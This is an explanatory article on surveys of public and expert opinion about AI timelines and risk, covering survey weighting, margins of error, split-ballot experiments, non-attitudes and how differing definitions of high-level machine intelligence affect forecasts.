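# Surveying the public about AI risk and timelines: definitions, pilot surveys and repeated waves

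## What these surveys ask and how a survey produces a percentage

Surveys of the public about artificial intelligence (AI) ask samples of ordinary adults what they expect from the technology and what they want done about it. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) note that US government strategy documents frequently cite such surveys and that the surveys influence AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

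Three kinds of question recur in these surveys. Timeline questions ask when some level of AI will exist, or how likely it is by a given date. Risk questions ask how likely AI is to do serious harm and how bad the harm would be. Governance questions describe a problem that AI causes and ask how much it matters that someone manages it.

In June 2018 the polling company YouGov ran an early survey with all three kinds of question, designed by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe at the Center for the Governance of AI, then based at the University of Oxford. The timeline question described high-level machine intelligence (roughly, machines that beat the typical person at almost every economically relevant task) and asked for the probability that it would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. *High-level machine intelligence* reports a median answer of 54% for 2028. One risk question asked how likely AI was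 to cause widespread harm in the next ten years, with seven answers from "very unlikely" (under 5%) to "very likely" (over 95%). For the governance questions, respondents read about problems from a list of 13, such as AI-assisted surveillance that violates privacy. They rated how likely each problem was to affect people within a decade and how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage it. In the *Executive summary*, Zhang and Dafoe call their findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

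### From 2,387 interviews to one percentage

YouGov draws on a panel of people who have signed up to take surveys online. For the 2018 survey, it interviewed 2,387 people and narrowed them to 2,000, using a procedure Zhang and Dafoe describe in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*. YouGov drew records from the 2016 American Community Survey, a very large government survey, to build a sampling frame, which is a list of people whose make-up mirrors the adult population. It then matched its respondents to the people in the frame on gender, age, race and education.

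Matching leaves some imbalance, so YouGov also weighted the 2,000 respondents, counting some as slightly more than one person and others as slightly less. To set the weights, it pooled the respondents with the frame and fitted a logistic regression that estimates the probability that a person belongs to the frame, given their age, gender, race, education and region. A high probability means that the survey reached too few people of that type. YouGov sorted people into ten groups by this probability and adjusted the weights until each group made up the same share of the sample as of the frame. Finally, it adjusted the weights to match the 2016 presidential vote and the population's share of each combination of gender, age, race and education.

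The published figure for any answer is the weighted share

$$\hat{p}=\frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of respondent $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that respondent gave the answer and 0 otherwise.

Zhang and Dafoe print the weighted shares, the unweighted shares and the raw counts side by side in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, and they show that weighting changed the results little. Of the 656 people who read the statement that AI and robots require careful management, 349 totally agreed, which is 53.2% before weighting and 51.4% after. On the question about the likelihood of harm from AI, weighting changed each answer's share by less than one percentage point. Presumably the matching had already removed most of the imbalance in these traits.

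Zhang and Dafoe also preregistered their analysis by filing a public plan in advance, which makes it harder to run many tests and report only the favorable results. They put the data and code online.

These adjustments correct only for the traits that YouGov measured and used. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, and so knows each person's chance of selection. The Pew Research Center builds its American Trends Panel this way, by drawing a national random sample of home addresses and recruiting people offline. It then surveys them online. In an opt-in sample like YouGov's, people choose to join, so nobody knows their chance of being included. The pollster has to hope that respondents who resemble the population in age and schooling also resemble it in whatever shapes their views of AI.

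People who join online panels may well have more technical experience than the general public, which could skew a survey about AI. About 37% of the 2018 sample had some computer science or programming experience (one college course was enough), and 58% of them supported developing AI, compared with 31% of everyone else. Combining the two groups gives the published figure of 41%. If, hypothetically, only a quarter of American adults had such experience, the same two rates would give 38%. YouGov did not weight on computing experience, and its matching and weighting on other traits would have done little to correct the difference.

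In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, "nationally representative" means that the weighted sample matches the country on the listed traits. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI, found that 14 claimed representative samples, and complained that researchers use the word "representative" inconsistently.

### Margin of error and design effect

Even a perfectly random sample differs from the population by the luck of the draw. The margin of error puts a size on that luck. For a share $p$ among $n$ respondents, at the customary 95% confidence level, it is

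$$\text{margin}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin is widest at $p=0.5$, so pollsters usually quote that case. For 2,000 respondents, the margin is $1.96\times\sqrt{0.25/2000}\approx 0.022$, or 2.2 percentage points either way. If a pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results should fall within this margin of the true value, according to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*. Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many interviews.

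The 2.2-point margin of error applies only to questions that all 2,000 people answered. Each respondent rated five global risks from a list of 15, so only 573 people judged the likelihood of harm from AI. The margin for that question is 4.1 points. It is 7 points for the 195 respondents with a computer science or engineering degree.

The gap between two answers has a wider margin of error than either answer alone, because a sample that happens to include too many supporters probably includes too few opponents. For a two-candidate race, Pew Research Center advises roughly doubling the margin for one candidate to get the margin for the lead. In 2018, 31% of respondents supported developing high-level machine intelligence and 27% opposed it. Because many respondents neither supported nor opposed it, the margin for this gap is somewhat less than double, about 3.3 points, which is slightly smaller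 than the four-point lead.

Or it would, if everyone counted equally. Weighting adds to the noise, because the pollster leans harder on the answers of a few people. Statisticians express the cost as a design effect:

$$\text{deff}=\frac{n\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

With equal weights, the design effect is 1. If half the respondents count for 0.5 and the other half for 1.5, it is 1.25. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which goes in the margin formula. Langer Research's *MOE* gives an example in which 1,000 interviews with a design effect of 1.5 have an effective sample size of 667, and the margin grows from 3.1 points to 3.8. At the same design effect, the full 2018 sample would have a margin of 2.7 points, and the margin for the gap between supporters and opponents would be 4.1 points, so the lead would no longer exceed its margin.

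A design effect of that size is ordinary. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.68 for a probability panel of 1,330 adults, which leaves an effective sample of about 790. Pew Research Center (2025) gives a margin of 1.6 points for the 5,410 adults in its AI survey, where the simple formula gives 1.3. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a margin of 3.9 points for 1,073 people, where the simple formula gives 3.0.

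Strictly speaking, YouGov's margin of error has no firm basis because, as Langer Research points out, the formula requires a probability sample. It is best read as the error expected if the weighted panel behaved like a random sample.

Sampling luck is only one source of polling error. Election polls can be checked against the results, but there will never be an official count of how many people fear AI. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared 10,443 election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the results. About 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin of error, when luck alone should produce 5%. Some of the excess comes from guesses about who will vote, which AI polls don't have to make, but unreachable respondents and awkward wording affect both kinds of poll.

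### Split-ballot experiments

Pollsters can test the effect of wording with a split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question. Because the groups differ only by chance, any difference in their answers beyond the margin of error must come from the wording.

The 2018 questionnaire contains several split ballots. In one, YouGov showed everyone the same ten technologies and asked a quarter of the sample which of them use artificial intelligence. The other quarters were asked about automation, machine learning or robotics instead. For Google Search, 36% said it uses artificial intelligence and 52% said it uses automation. With about 500 people in each group, the margin for that difference is around 6 points, so the word clearly mattered. In another experiment, respondents read that careful management was necessary for AI, for robots, or for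 both, and 84%, 82% and 82% agreed. Those differences are well within chance. A split ballot is just as useful when it finds no clear difference, because researchers then don't need to worry about which phrase they use.

The method also works fairly well with opt-in panels. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among the people who took part, though the effect may be larger or smaller among adults who would never join a panel. Random assignment is still standard. For example, the questionnaire for Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey on AI, has a flag that randomly assigns panelists to one of two forms.

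### Opinions that did not exist before the question

The arithmetic above depends on each respondent having an opinion to report, which is often doubtful with AI. In December 2022 only 26% of American adults had heard or read a lot about AI and 15% had heard nothing at all, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 132* (2023). Eileen Yam, who studies the subject at Pew, later told 80,000 Hours that 95% had by then heard at least a little, but that on some questions close to a fifth of respondents, or slightly more, still choose "not sure". In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 18% did not know whether AI had been good or bad for healthcare, and 23% did not know about crime fighting.

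People who don't know but answer anyway are a bigger problem than those who admit they don't know. The classic evidence on them comes from *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964), which used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected from coin flips. If the rest had changed their minds, answers four years apart should have agreed less than answers two years apart, but on the whole they did not.

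Converse proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. If a share $s$ has fixed opinions, then $s+(1-s)/2$ of respondents will take the same side twice, so 13 in 20 implies that $s$ is only 30%. The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, whether government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. Converse estimated that under 20% of the electorate had real opinions on that issue. The random answers of the rest became known as non-attitudes.

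Christopher Achen, Robert Erikson and others disputed this, arguing that people may hold steady views that vague questions measure badly. Smith (1981) reviews the dispute in *Nonattitudes*. Converse replied, reasonably, that people who had brought up a topic unprompted gave much more stable answers to the same questions. If wording were the whole problem, their answers should have been unstable too. Smith doubted that there was a sharp line between having an opinion and having none, and thought that people range from no opinion, through loose and changeable ones, to settled ones. That view fits the evidence better than either extreme.

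George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the Cincinnati area about a law that did not exist, the "Public Affairs Act", and 33% took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills and got opinions from 26% to 31%. Far fewer people give an opinion when a survey offers an easy way to decline. HuffPost recounts that in one experiment, opinions on the fictitious act fell from 24% to 4% when Bishop's team let people answer that they hadn't thought much about the issue. HuffPost and YouGov repeated the question online in 2013 with "unsure" as an option, and 15% gave an opinion.

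They also ran a split ballot. When one group read that President Obama wanted to repeal the act, 39% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats disagreed. When another group read that Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it, 28% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans disagreed.

Those respondents knew nothing about the Monetary Control Act, but their answers were hardly random, and this is the best argument for taking such answers seriously. According to Smith, many favored the obscure act because they wanted to curb inflation and thought it sounded like a law that would do so. It was actually about bank regulation. Sturgis and Smith (2010) reached a similar view in *Fictitious issues revisited* after asking the British public about invented policy issues. People looked for a likely meaning and then answered according to their party loyalties. They were more likely to do this if they called themselves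 interested in politics, and less likely if they knew more about it. On this account, an answer about something unfamiliar is a poor guide to opinion on it but a reasonable guide to some broader disposition.

The 2018 survey fits that account. Few respondents had probably thought much about high-level machine intelligence before YouGov described it to them, yet their support for developing it correlated at 0.61 with their support for developing AI in general. Random answers would show no correlation, though some of the 0.61 may only reflect people's habits in using a five-point scale. A general liking or distrust of technology is enough to decide whether to support something new, but it helps much less in estimating the probability of high-level machine intelligence by 2028.

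## How surveys define high-level machine intelligence

A 2018 survey defined high-level machine intelligence as existing when machines can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today", and do each of them "better than the median human (today)". Respondents who had never thought about the subject had little else to base their answers on. Other surveys use the same term, or just "HLMI", for thresholds that are much easier or much harder to reach.

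### Where the wordings came from

AI researchers polled one another about human-level AI long before anyone polled the public. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". At a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can handle most kinds of mental work), another team asked about three tests: passing for human in conversation, passing a third-grade exam and doing Nobel-quality research. Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe both polls in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

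Müller and Bostrom wanted the results of their 2012 and 2013 survey of experts to be comparable with those of earlier surveys, but without using the same terms. They found "human-level intelligence" elusive and expected some researchers to object to it. Terms like "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" would have associated the questionnaire with particular groups. So they coined "high-level machine intelligence" and defined it as the ability to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

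This definition is about behavior, so respondents don't have to decide whether the machine really thinks. But one expert replied that they couldn't tell what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom later had doubts about the word "most". In an economy with ten professions, where six office professions employ a third of the workforce, a machine that masters those six can do most professions but not the jobs that most people have.

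Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, started from this definition for a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers and deliberately made it more demanding. They said high-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The *2016 ESPAI questions printout* from the research project AI Impacts contains the full questionnaire, which gives respondents two further instructions. They should ignore any aspect of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, and they should "think feasibility, not adoption". AI Impacts used exactly the same text in 2022.

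Zhang and Dafoe, who had both worked on the 2016 survey, ran a pilot survey of the American public in July 2017. They asked about computer systems that "operate with the intelligence of an average human being". The Center for the Governance of AI describes this as the definition from the 2016 survey, but the wording it prints is much weaker than that survey's. It doesn't mention cost or require machines to do every task, and it compares them with the average person instead of human workers. This wording is closer to Michie's question from 1972.

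The 2018 survey again defined high-level machine intelligence in terms of tasks, but with "almost all" in place of "every" and no condition about cost. According to a footnote in the report, many people would consider this definition equivalent to human-level machine intelligence, a notion Müller and Bostrom had tried to avoid.

A year later, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, made the 2018 text more precise for a new survey of researchers. They replaced "almost all" with more than 90%, and the median human with "the median human paid to do that task in 2019". They defined the tasks as those in the Occupational Information Network, a widely used dataset of the tasks required in current occupations. They also changed the name to "human-level machine intelligence", which has the same initials. People who had taken part in 2016 got the old text, so that the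 team could compare their answers over time. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* says that, because of the rewording, much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with the 2016 and 2022 results.

Recent surveys mostly ask about AGI, and their definitions vary just as much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defined AGI as AI that is "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", whatever else it can do. Field wanted a concrete benchmark that would still fit various ideas of superhuman AI.

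The most detailed definition is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public from April and May 2026. A system qualifies if it is commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It is measured against human performance in 2025 and may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

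| Survey | Share of tasks | Human standard | Cost limit | Physical work | One system or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions | Typical human | None | Not mentioned | One |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than humans | Not mentioned | "Machines" |
| Center for the Governance of AI, 2017 pilot | Unspecified | Average human | None | Not mentioned | "Systems" |
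| Center for the Governance of AI, 2018 | Almost all economically relevant tasks | Median human | None | Not mentioned | "Machines" |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | More than 90% of listed tasks | Median person paid for the task | None | Part of the list | Many, collectively |
| Field, 2025 | STEM research | Best human scientists | None | Not mentioned | "Systems" |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in each occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Five times human labor | Excluded | One |

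### All office work, no plumbing

A system that does all office work superbly but can't do physical work, such as fixing a pipe, fails the 2016 definition, which covers every task. It can meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which leaves out physical work. It fails the 2019 definition if physical tasks make up a tenth or more of the list, as they surely do. It probably fails the 2018 definition too, although respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as "almost all". It has a decent chance of meeting the definition that uses "most professions".

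Respondents may not have read the definitions this way, because the 2012, 2016 and 2018 texts do not specify whether physical work counts. When Müller and Bostrom asked experts which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, 48% picked cognitive science and only 4% picked robotics. Many of them presumably pictured a mind and gave little thought to physical work, though 35% did pick "embodied systems".

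The public may be more likely than experts to think of robots. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) cites a British survey in which 155 of the 622 people who described AI treated it as another word for robots. In the 2018 split ballot, 64% of respondents thought social robots use AI, the highest share for any of the ten technologies. If experts tend to imagine software and the public tends to imagine robots, the two groups may be forecasting different things even when they read the same words.

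There is a good case for leaving physical work out of the definition. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes one forecasting site's definition of AGI as too strict because it includes general robotic abilities. Robotics lags behind, so an AI that could do remote jobs or help with scientific research might arrive well before a machine that meets that definition. But someone who wants to know when machines could replace human labor in general needs a definition that covers physical work such as plumbing.

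The 2016 and 2018 surveys both make an exception for jury service, but on different grounds. In 2016, respondents ignored only the parts of a task where being human helps, while in 2018 they ignored whole tasks that law or custom reserves for humans. Taken literally, the 2018 rule means that if a country banned AI from practicing medicine, medical tasks would no longer count, and high-level machine intelligence would become easier to achieve.

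### Better than most people, worse than most professionals

Suppose a program badly translates Japanese contracts into English. The median American can't translate them at all, so the program meets the 2018 standard. It fails the 2019 standard because the median person paid to translate them is good at it.

This makes the 2018 threshold uneven, although the definition was meant to capture broad competence. It sets a low bar for work that takes years of training, such as law and programming, because the median human does that work very badly. The bar is high for housekeeping tasks such as making a bed or clearing a table, which nearly everyone can do and the median human does very well.

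Respondents may well have corrected for this without noticing. Müller and Bostrom's "typical human" has the same problem, since a typical human can't perform surgery, and many readers probably thought of a typical surgeon instead. The 2018 text gives travel agents' common-sense questions as an example of a task, which may also have led people to think of professionals. But a survey can't show which respondents took the wording literally.

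The 2016 text refers to "human workers" but does not specify which ones. The Center for the Governance of AI takes it to mean that machines are better than all humans at all tasks. A respondent could also take it to mean better than the workers who would otherwise get the job, which is a much lower bar. Even a detailed definition can be restated inaccurately. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition refers to the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote in the same article describes the standard as outperforming "the top human performance".

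Müller and Bostrom asked separately about superintelligence, which they defined as machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Their definition of high-level machine intelligence also refers to most professions, so the two differ only in which humans the machine is compared with and the margin required. Respondents in Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* forecast AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence without being given definitions.

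Pollsters can also ask about specific tasks instead of setting a general threshold. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, respondents compared AI a decade from now with people who do particular tasks professionally. For translation, 57% expected AI to be better than the professionals, compared with 26% for visual art. Respondents have to combine such different expectations to answer a single question about "almost all tasks". Questions about individual tasks are easier to answer and have a clear human standard, but the results don't give a date for anything like high-level machine intelligence.

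### Able, but too expensive

Suppose a lawyer charges $100 to draft a letter and a machine can draft a better one for $300. The machine is too expensive to meet the 2016 definition, but it meets the Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit, which would be $500 here. The other definitions have no cost limit, so a machine that could draft the letter for $1 million would also count.

Whether cost belongs in the definition depends on the purpose of the question. Grace and colleagues introduce their definition by noting that the social consequences would be profound if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively than human workers, and a machine that costs more than the workers it could replace will have fewer such consequences. Price seems less important for questions about danger, because a government might pay a great deal for a machine that designs weapons.

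Costs are also hard to define. *Hurtling through 2026*, a forum post, considers whether AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) can organize a child's birthday party. They may manage the whole task, but only with more set-up work and higher running costs than a parent would accept. The Forecasting Research Institute's limit covers only running costs. The 2016 text requires "unaided" machines, which might exclude agents that need careful human preparation, or only those that need human help during the task.

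Surveys also differ on whether a machine counts if nobody has built or released it. Respondents to the 2016 survey considered feasibility. For narrower milestones such as folding laundry, the questionnaire defined this as one of the best-resourced labs being able to do it within a year if it chose to. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues instead asked when the milestones would be "achieved and made public", because that is easier to check, but they didn't add this condition to their definition of human-level machine intelligence.

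The 2018 question asked whether high-level machine intelligence "will exist", which doesn't require the machines to be on sale. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a commercial product, which excludes a model that its developer uses only internally. It also asked people to predict when most of its panelists would agree that AGI exists. This gives the forecast a clear resolution, but respondents must also predict the panel's judgment.

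### The agents of late 2026

These cases are no longer very hypothetical. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 the evaluation organization METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with an 80% success rate. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

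AI agents are quite close to the office system that can't fix a pipe. They fail the 2016 definition because "every task" includes manual work they can't do, and they fail the 2019 definition for the same reason. They come closer to meeting the 2018 definition. Agents beat the median person at many desk tasks, if only because the median person has never learned to program or draft a contract. They fall short mostly on physical work, which the definition never mentions. A respondent who assumes that "tasks" means things done at a computer could reasonably conclude that high-level machine intelligence has arrived or is about to.

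Müller and Bostrom's definition is the easiest to argue about. If "most professions" means more than half of the professions on a list full of office jobs, the agents might come close to meeting it. But practicing a profession takes more than doing its tasks one at a time. If a job consists of five tasks in a row, an agent that has an 80% chance of succeeding at each and can't go back to fix mistakes will complete the whole job only about a third of the time ($0.8^5\approx 0.33$). 80,000 Hours makes a similar complaint about the forecasting site's definition, which omits the ability to pursue long projects. Definitions based on separate tasks, like those of 2018 and 2019, have the same gap.

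Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers they surveyed when all occupations would be "fully automatable". They considered this logically similar to their main question, but respondents gave much later dates for it.

Field's definition is unusual because an AI could meet it while failing at most ordinary jobs. It is also unclear whether the definition covers an agent that outperforms the best mathematicians but can't run a laboratory experiment.

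What counts as one system is also an open question. The 2019 definition clearly allows several agents to divide up a job, since machines only have to manage the tasks "collectively". Müller and Bostrom asked for a single machine. It is unclear whether a team of copies of one model would qualify under their definition, and there was little reason to ask in 2012.

### When "today" is no longer today

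The word "today" appears twice in the 2018 definition, once for the tasks and once for the humans. The meaning was clear in June 2018, but if a pollster used the same wording with a new sample in late 2026, both reference points would move forward by eight years.

The list of tasks would change as some kinds of work disappeared and others emerged. If respondents take "economically relevant" to mean work that people still get paid for, AI progress would itself change the list, because a task would drop out once machines took it over completely. The remaining tasks would be the ones that are hard for machines, so the threshold would move further away as the technology advanced.

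The median human changes as well. Many people now use AI at work, and the definition doesn't specify whether the human in the comparison can use it. The 2016 text requires the machines, but not the workers, to be unaided. It also contains no date, so its meaning can change over time in the same way, with nothing in the wording to show it.

Later designers dealt with this by writing the year into the definition, as in "paid to do that task in 2019" or the Forecasting Research Institute's reference to performance in 2025. This keeps the human standard constant, but someone who answers in 2035 will have to remember how well people did their jobs ten years earlier. The tasks can also still change, since the 2019 text refers to a dataset of current occupations without saying which edition to use.

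A pollster who wants to repeat the 2018 question must therefore either keep the word "today", which now refers to a later date, or change the wording to "in 2018". A split ballot with both versions would show whether the difference affects respondents' answers. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, call AI "a varied and shifting concept", and in this question the human performance that AI is compared with also changes over time.

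Of the examples in the 2018 text, the one about travel agents has dated the most. It says machines would have to manage "subtle common-sense questions such as those that travel agents would ask." This suggested a demanding standard at the time, because phone assistants were poor at such conversations. Someone who has since planned a vacation with a chatbot may see the same example as proof that high-level machine intelligence already exists. The question has no separate answer for people who believe this, so they would have to enter 100% for 10, 20 and 50 years, just like someone who is certain that it will arrive within the decade.

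## Whether the definition changes the forecast

In 2018, American adults expected high-level machine intelligence decades sooner than AI researchers did. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of existing by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. To compare these answers with the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, Zhang and Dafoe fitted a smooth curve to each person's three probabilities and averaged the curves. The public's average curve reaches 50% in 2026, according to the Center for the Governance of AI, and the researchers' curve does so in 2061.

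The two groups read different definitions. The researchers' definition was harder to satisfy because it required machines to do every task more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues pointed out, when explaining their choice of definition, that people should forecast a later date for a harder milestone, other things being equal. Some of the 35-year gap might therefore come from the wording.

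Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the difference between the two levels of machine intelligence explained the gap. They thought the gap was too large, and they reported that Americans in a pilot survey had given similarly early dates after reading the researchers' definition. They are probably right about most of the gap, but neither reason supports their conclusion well. Other surveys, including one that Zhang ran later, provide better evidence.

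### The pilot of July 2017

Zhang and Dafoe ran the pilot on July 13 and 14, 2017, on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. The median answers were somewhat lower than those in the main survey a year later.

| Years ahead | Pilot, 2017 | Main survey, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 54% |
| 20 | 62% | 70% |
| 50 | 83% | 88% |

A pilot like this could have separated the effect of the definition from the effect of who answers. Write $F$ for the year in which a group's forecast reaches 50%, with $R$ for researchers, $P$ for the public, and "hard" and "easy" for the 2016 and 2018 definitions. Then

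$$F_{R,\text{hard}}-F_{P,\text{easy}}=\left(F_{R,\text{hard}}-F_{P,\text{hard}}\right)+\left(F_{P,\text{hard}}-F_{P,\text{easy}}\right)$$

The left side is the 35-year gap. On the right, the first bracket is the difference between researchers' and the public's forecasts under one definition, and the second is the difference between the public's forecasts under two definitions. The 2016 and 2018 surveys supply every term except $F_{P,\text{hard}}$, the date the public would give for the hard definition.

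The pilot doesn't supply it either, if the report prints the pilot's text correctly, because that text is much weaker than the 2016 definition. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, a Future of Life Institute podcast from January 2019, Zhang also said the pilot had used the 2016 definition. So either the report prints the wrong text or both descriptions of the pilot's definition are mistaken. If the printed text is correct, the pilot shows that Americans gave early dates for two fairly easy definitions, and the hard one remains untested.

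The pilot's different definition could explain its lower figures, but so could its different sample or the year between the two surveys. YouGov matched its 2018 respondents to the adult population, while the pilot used Mechanical Turk, which attracts people who earn money online and may know more about computers. In the 2018 survey, people with a computer science or engineering degree gave high-level machine intelligence a 48% chance by 2028 on average, compared with 55% for everyone else. A more technical sample might therefore account for much of the 10-point difference.

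Zhang was more cautious on the podcast than in the report. She acknowledged that the 2016 survey's more demanding definition "might have caused some difference", and said her team would ask researchers a more comparable question that year.

### When both groups read similar definitions

That survey took place in late 2019, with a few corrected questionnaires in early 2020. Zhang and colleagues gave 289 researchers a definition close to the one the public had read, though it still compared machines with people paid to do each task. The researchers' aggregate forecast reached a 50% probability in 2060. When the team reanalyzed the 2016 answers with the same method, they got 2058, so the easier definition had not produced an earlier date. The researchers' date was still 34 years later than the public's.

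People from the 2016 survey, however, got the old, harder definition again in 2019. The 49 whose answers could be matched had a combined forecast of 2062 in 2016 and 2076 in 2019, so within the 2019 survey the harder definition went with a date 16 years later than the easier one. Perhaps researchers in general had come to expect later dates, and the easier definition offset this change among the new respondents. But 49 people is a small group, the shift from 2062 to 2076 was not statistically significant, and nobody had assigned the definitions at random. Even if all 16 years came from the definition, they would explain less than half of the gap.

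The computer scientist Toby Walsh had already made a more direct comparison in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). In January and February 2017, he gave the same questionnaire to 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of The Conversation, a news website that publishes articles by academics. All of them read Müller and Bostrom's definition, which covers most professions, not all.

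| Group | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2035 | 2061 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 2026 | 2039 |

Even with the same definition, the readers' forecast was 22 years earlier than the AI researchers'. The readers also classified more occupations as at risk of automation within two decades, an average of 36.5 out of 70, compared with 31.1 for the AI researchers.

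This is the best support for Zhang and Dafoe's conclusion, but the readers were not typical of the general public. About 85% had a university degree, and only 29% lived in the United States. They found the survey through an article about a poker program that had just beaten some of the world's top players. The article also discussed which jobs machines could take over. People who click through from such an article may be unusually excited or worried about AI. But Americans with technical degrees gave more cautious forecasts than other Americans in 2018, so an educated readership might understate the gap.

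Walsh's results also suggest that experts pay little attention to the definition. His AI researchers read one of the easiest definitions to meet and answered 2061. A year earlier, Grace and colleagues had given other researchers one of the hardest and also got 2061. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had read the same definition as Walsh's but answered 2040. Walsh attributed the earlier date to the sample, since 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence and might be expected to think it was close.

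Differences between respondents can be even larger. In the 2016 survey, researchers who had gone to university in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had gone to university in North America expected it in 74, although both groups read the same wording.

Zhang suggested on the podcast that the public might have a different idea from experts of what AI is. If so, Walsh's readers and researchers were not forecasting the same thing, and giving both groups the same text does not fully solve the problem of definitions, because people can interpret the same words differently. Zhang also suggested that the public doesn't understand what AI research involves, in which case the gap would reflect a difference in knowledge.

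More recently, the public has sometimes given later dates than experts. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups when AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert answered 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. This milestone is much narrower than high-level machine intelligence, and both groups had seen eight more years of AI than respondents in 2018. Still, the 2026 result means that the public's early dates in 2018 don't reflect a permanent tendency.

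### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

A contrast within the expert surveys shows that a difference in wording could produce a gap of 35 years, although Zhang and Dafoe thought it could not.

In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked most of the researchers they surveyed about high-level machine intelligence and a subset about the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, high-level machine intelligence, which can do every task, should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers expected full automation 75 years later than high-level machine intelligence.

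AI Impacts repeated both questions in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of all three surveys.

| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

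In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. That survey seems to be the latest in the series. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still relies on the 2023 figures.

The comparison is not a clean split-ballot experiment, because more than the definition changed. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the difference in forecasts.

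In the preprint of their paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) mention two more possibilities that came up when they tested the questions. Respondents may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Or they may forecast when employers will adopt the machines, although they were told in both questions to consider only what is feasible.

Physical work can't fully explain the difference between the forecasts. In 2016, the median forecasts for automating the job of AI researcher ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where the respondents had studied. That job involves very little physical work, and it surely falls under "every task", for which the combined forecast was 45 years. When respondents in 2023 named jobs that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, so they don't seem to have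 been thinking of plumbers and electricians.

Thinking about particular jobs beforehand may not explain much either. Walsh's experts went through 70 occupations before his question about high-level machine intelligence and still answered 2061. This is only indirect evidence, because his definition covered most professions and going through 70 jobs is different from picking the hardest one to automate.

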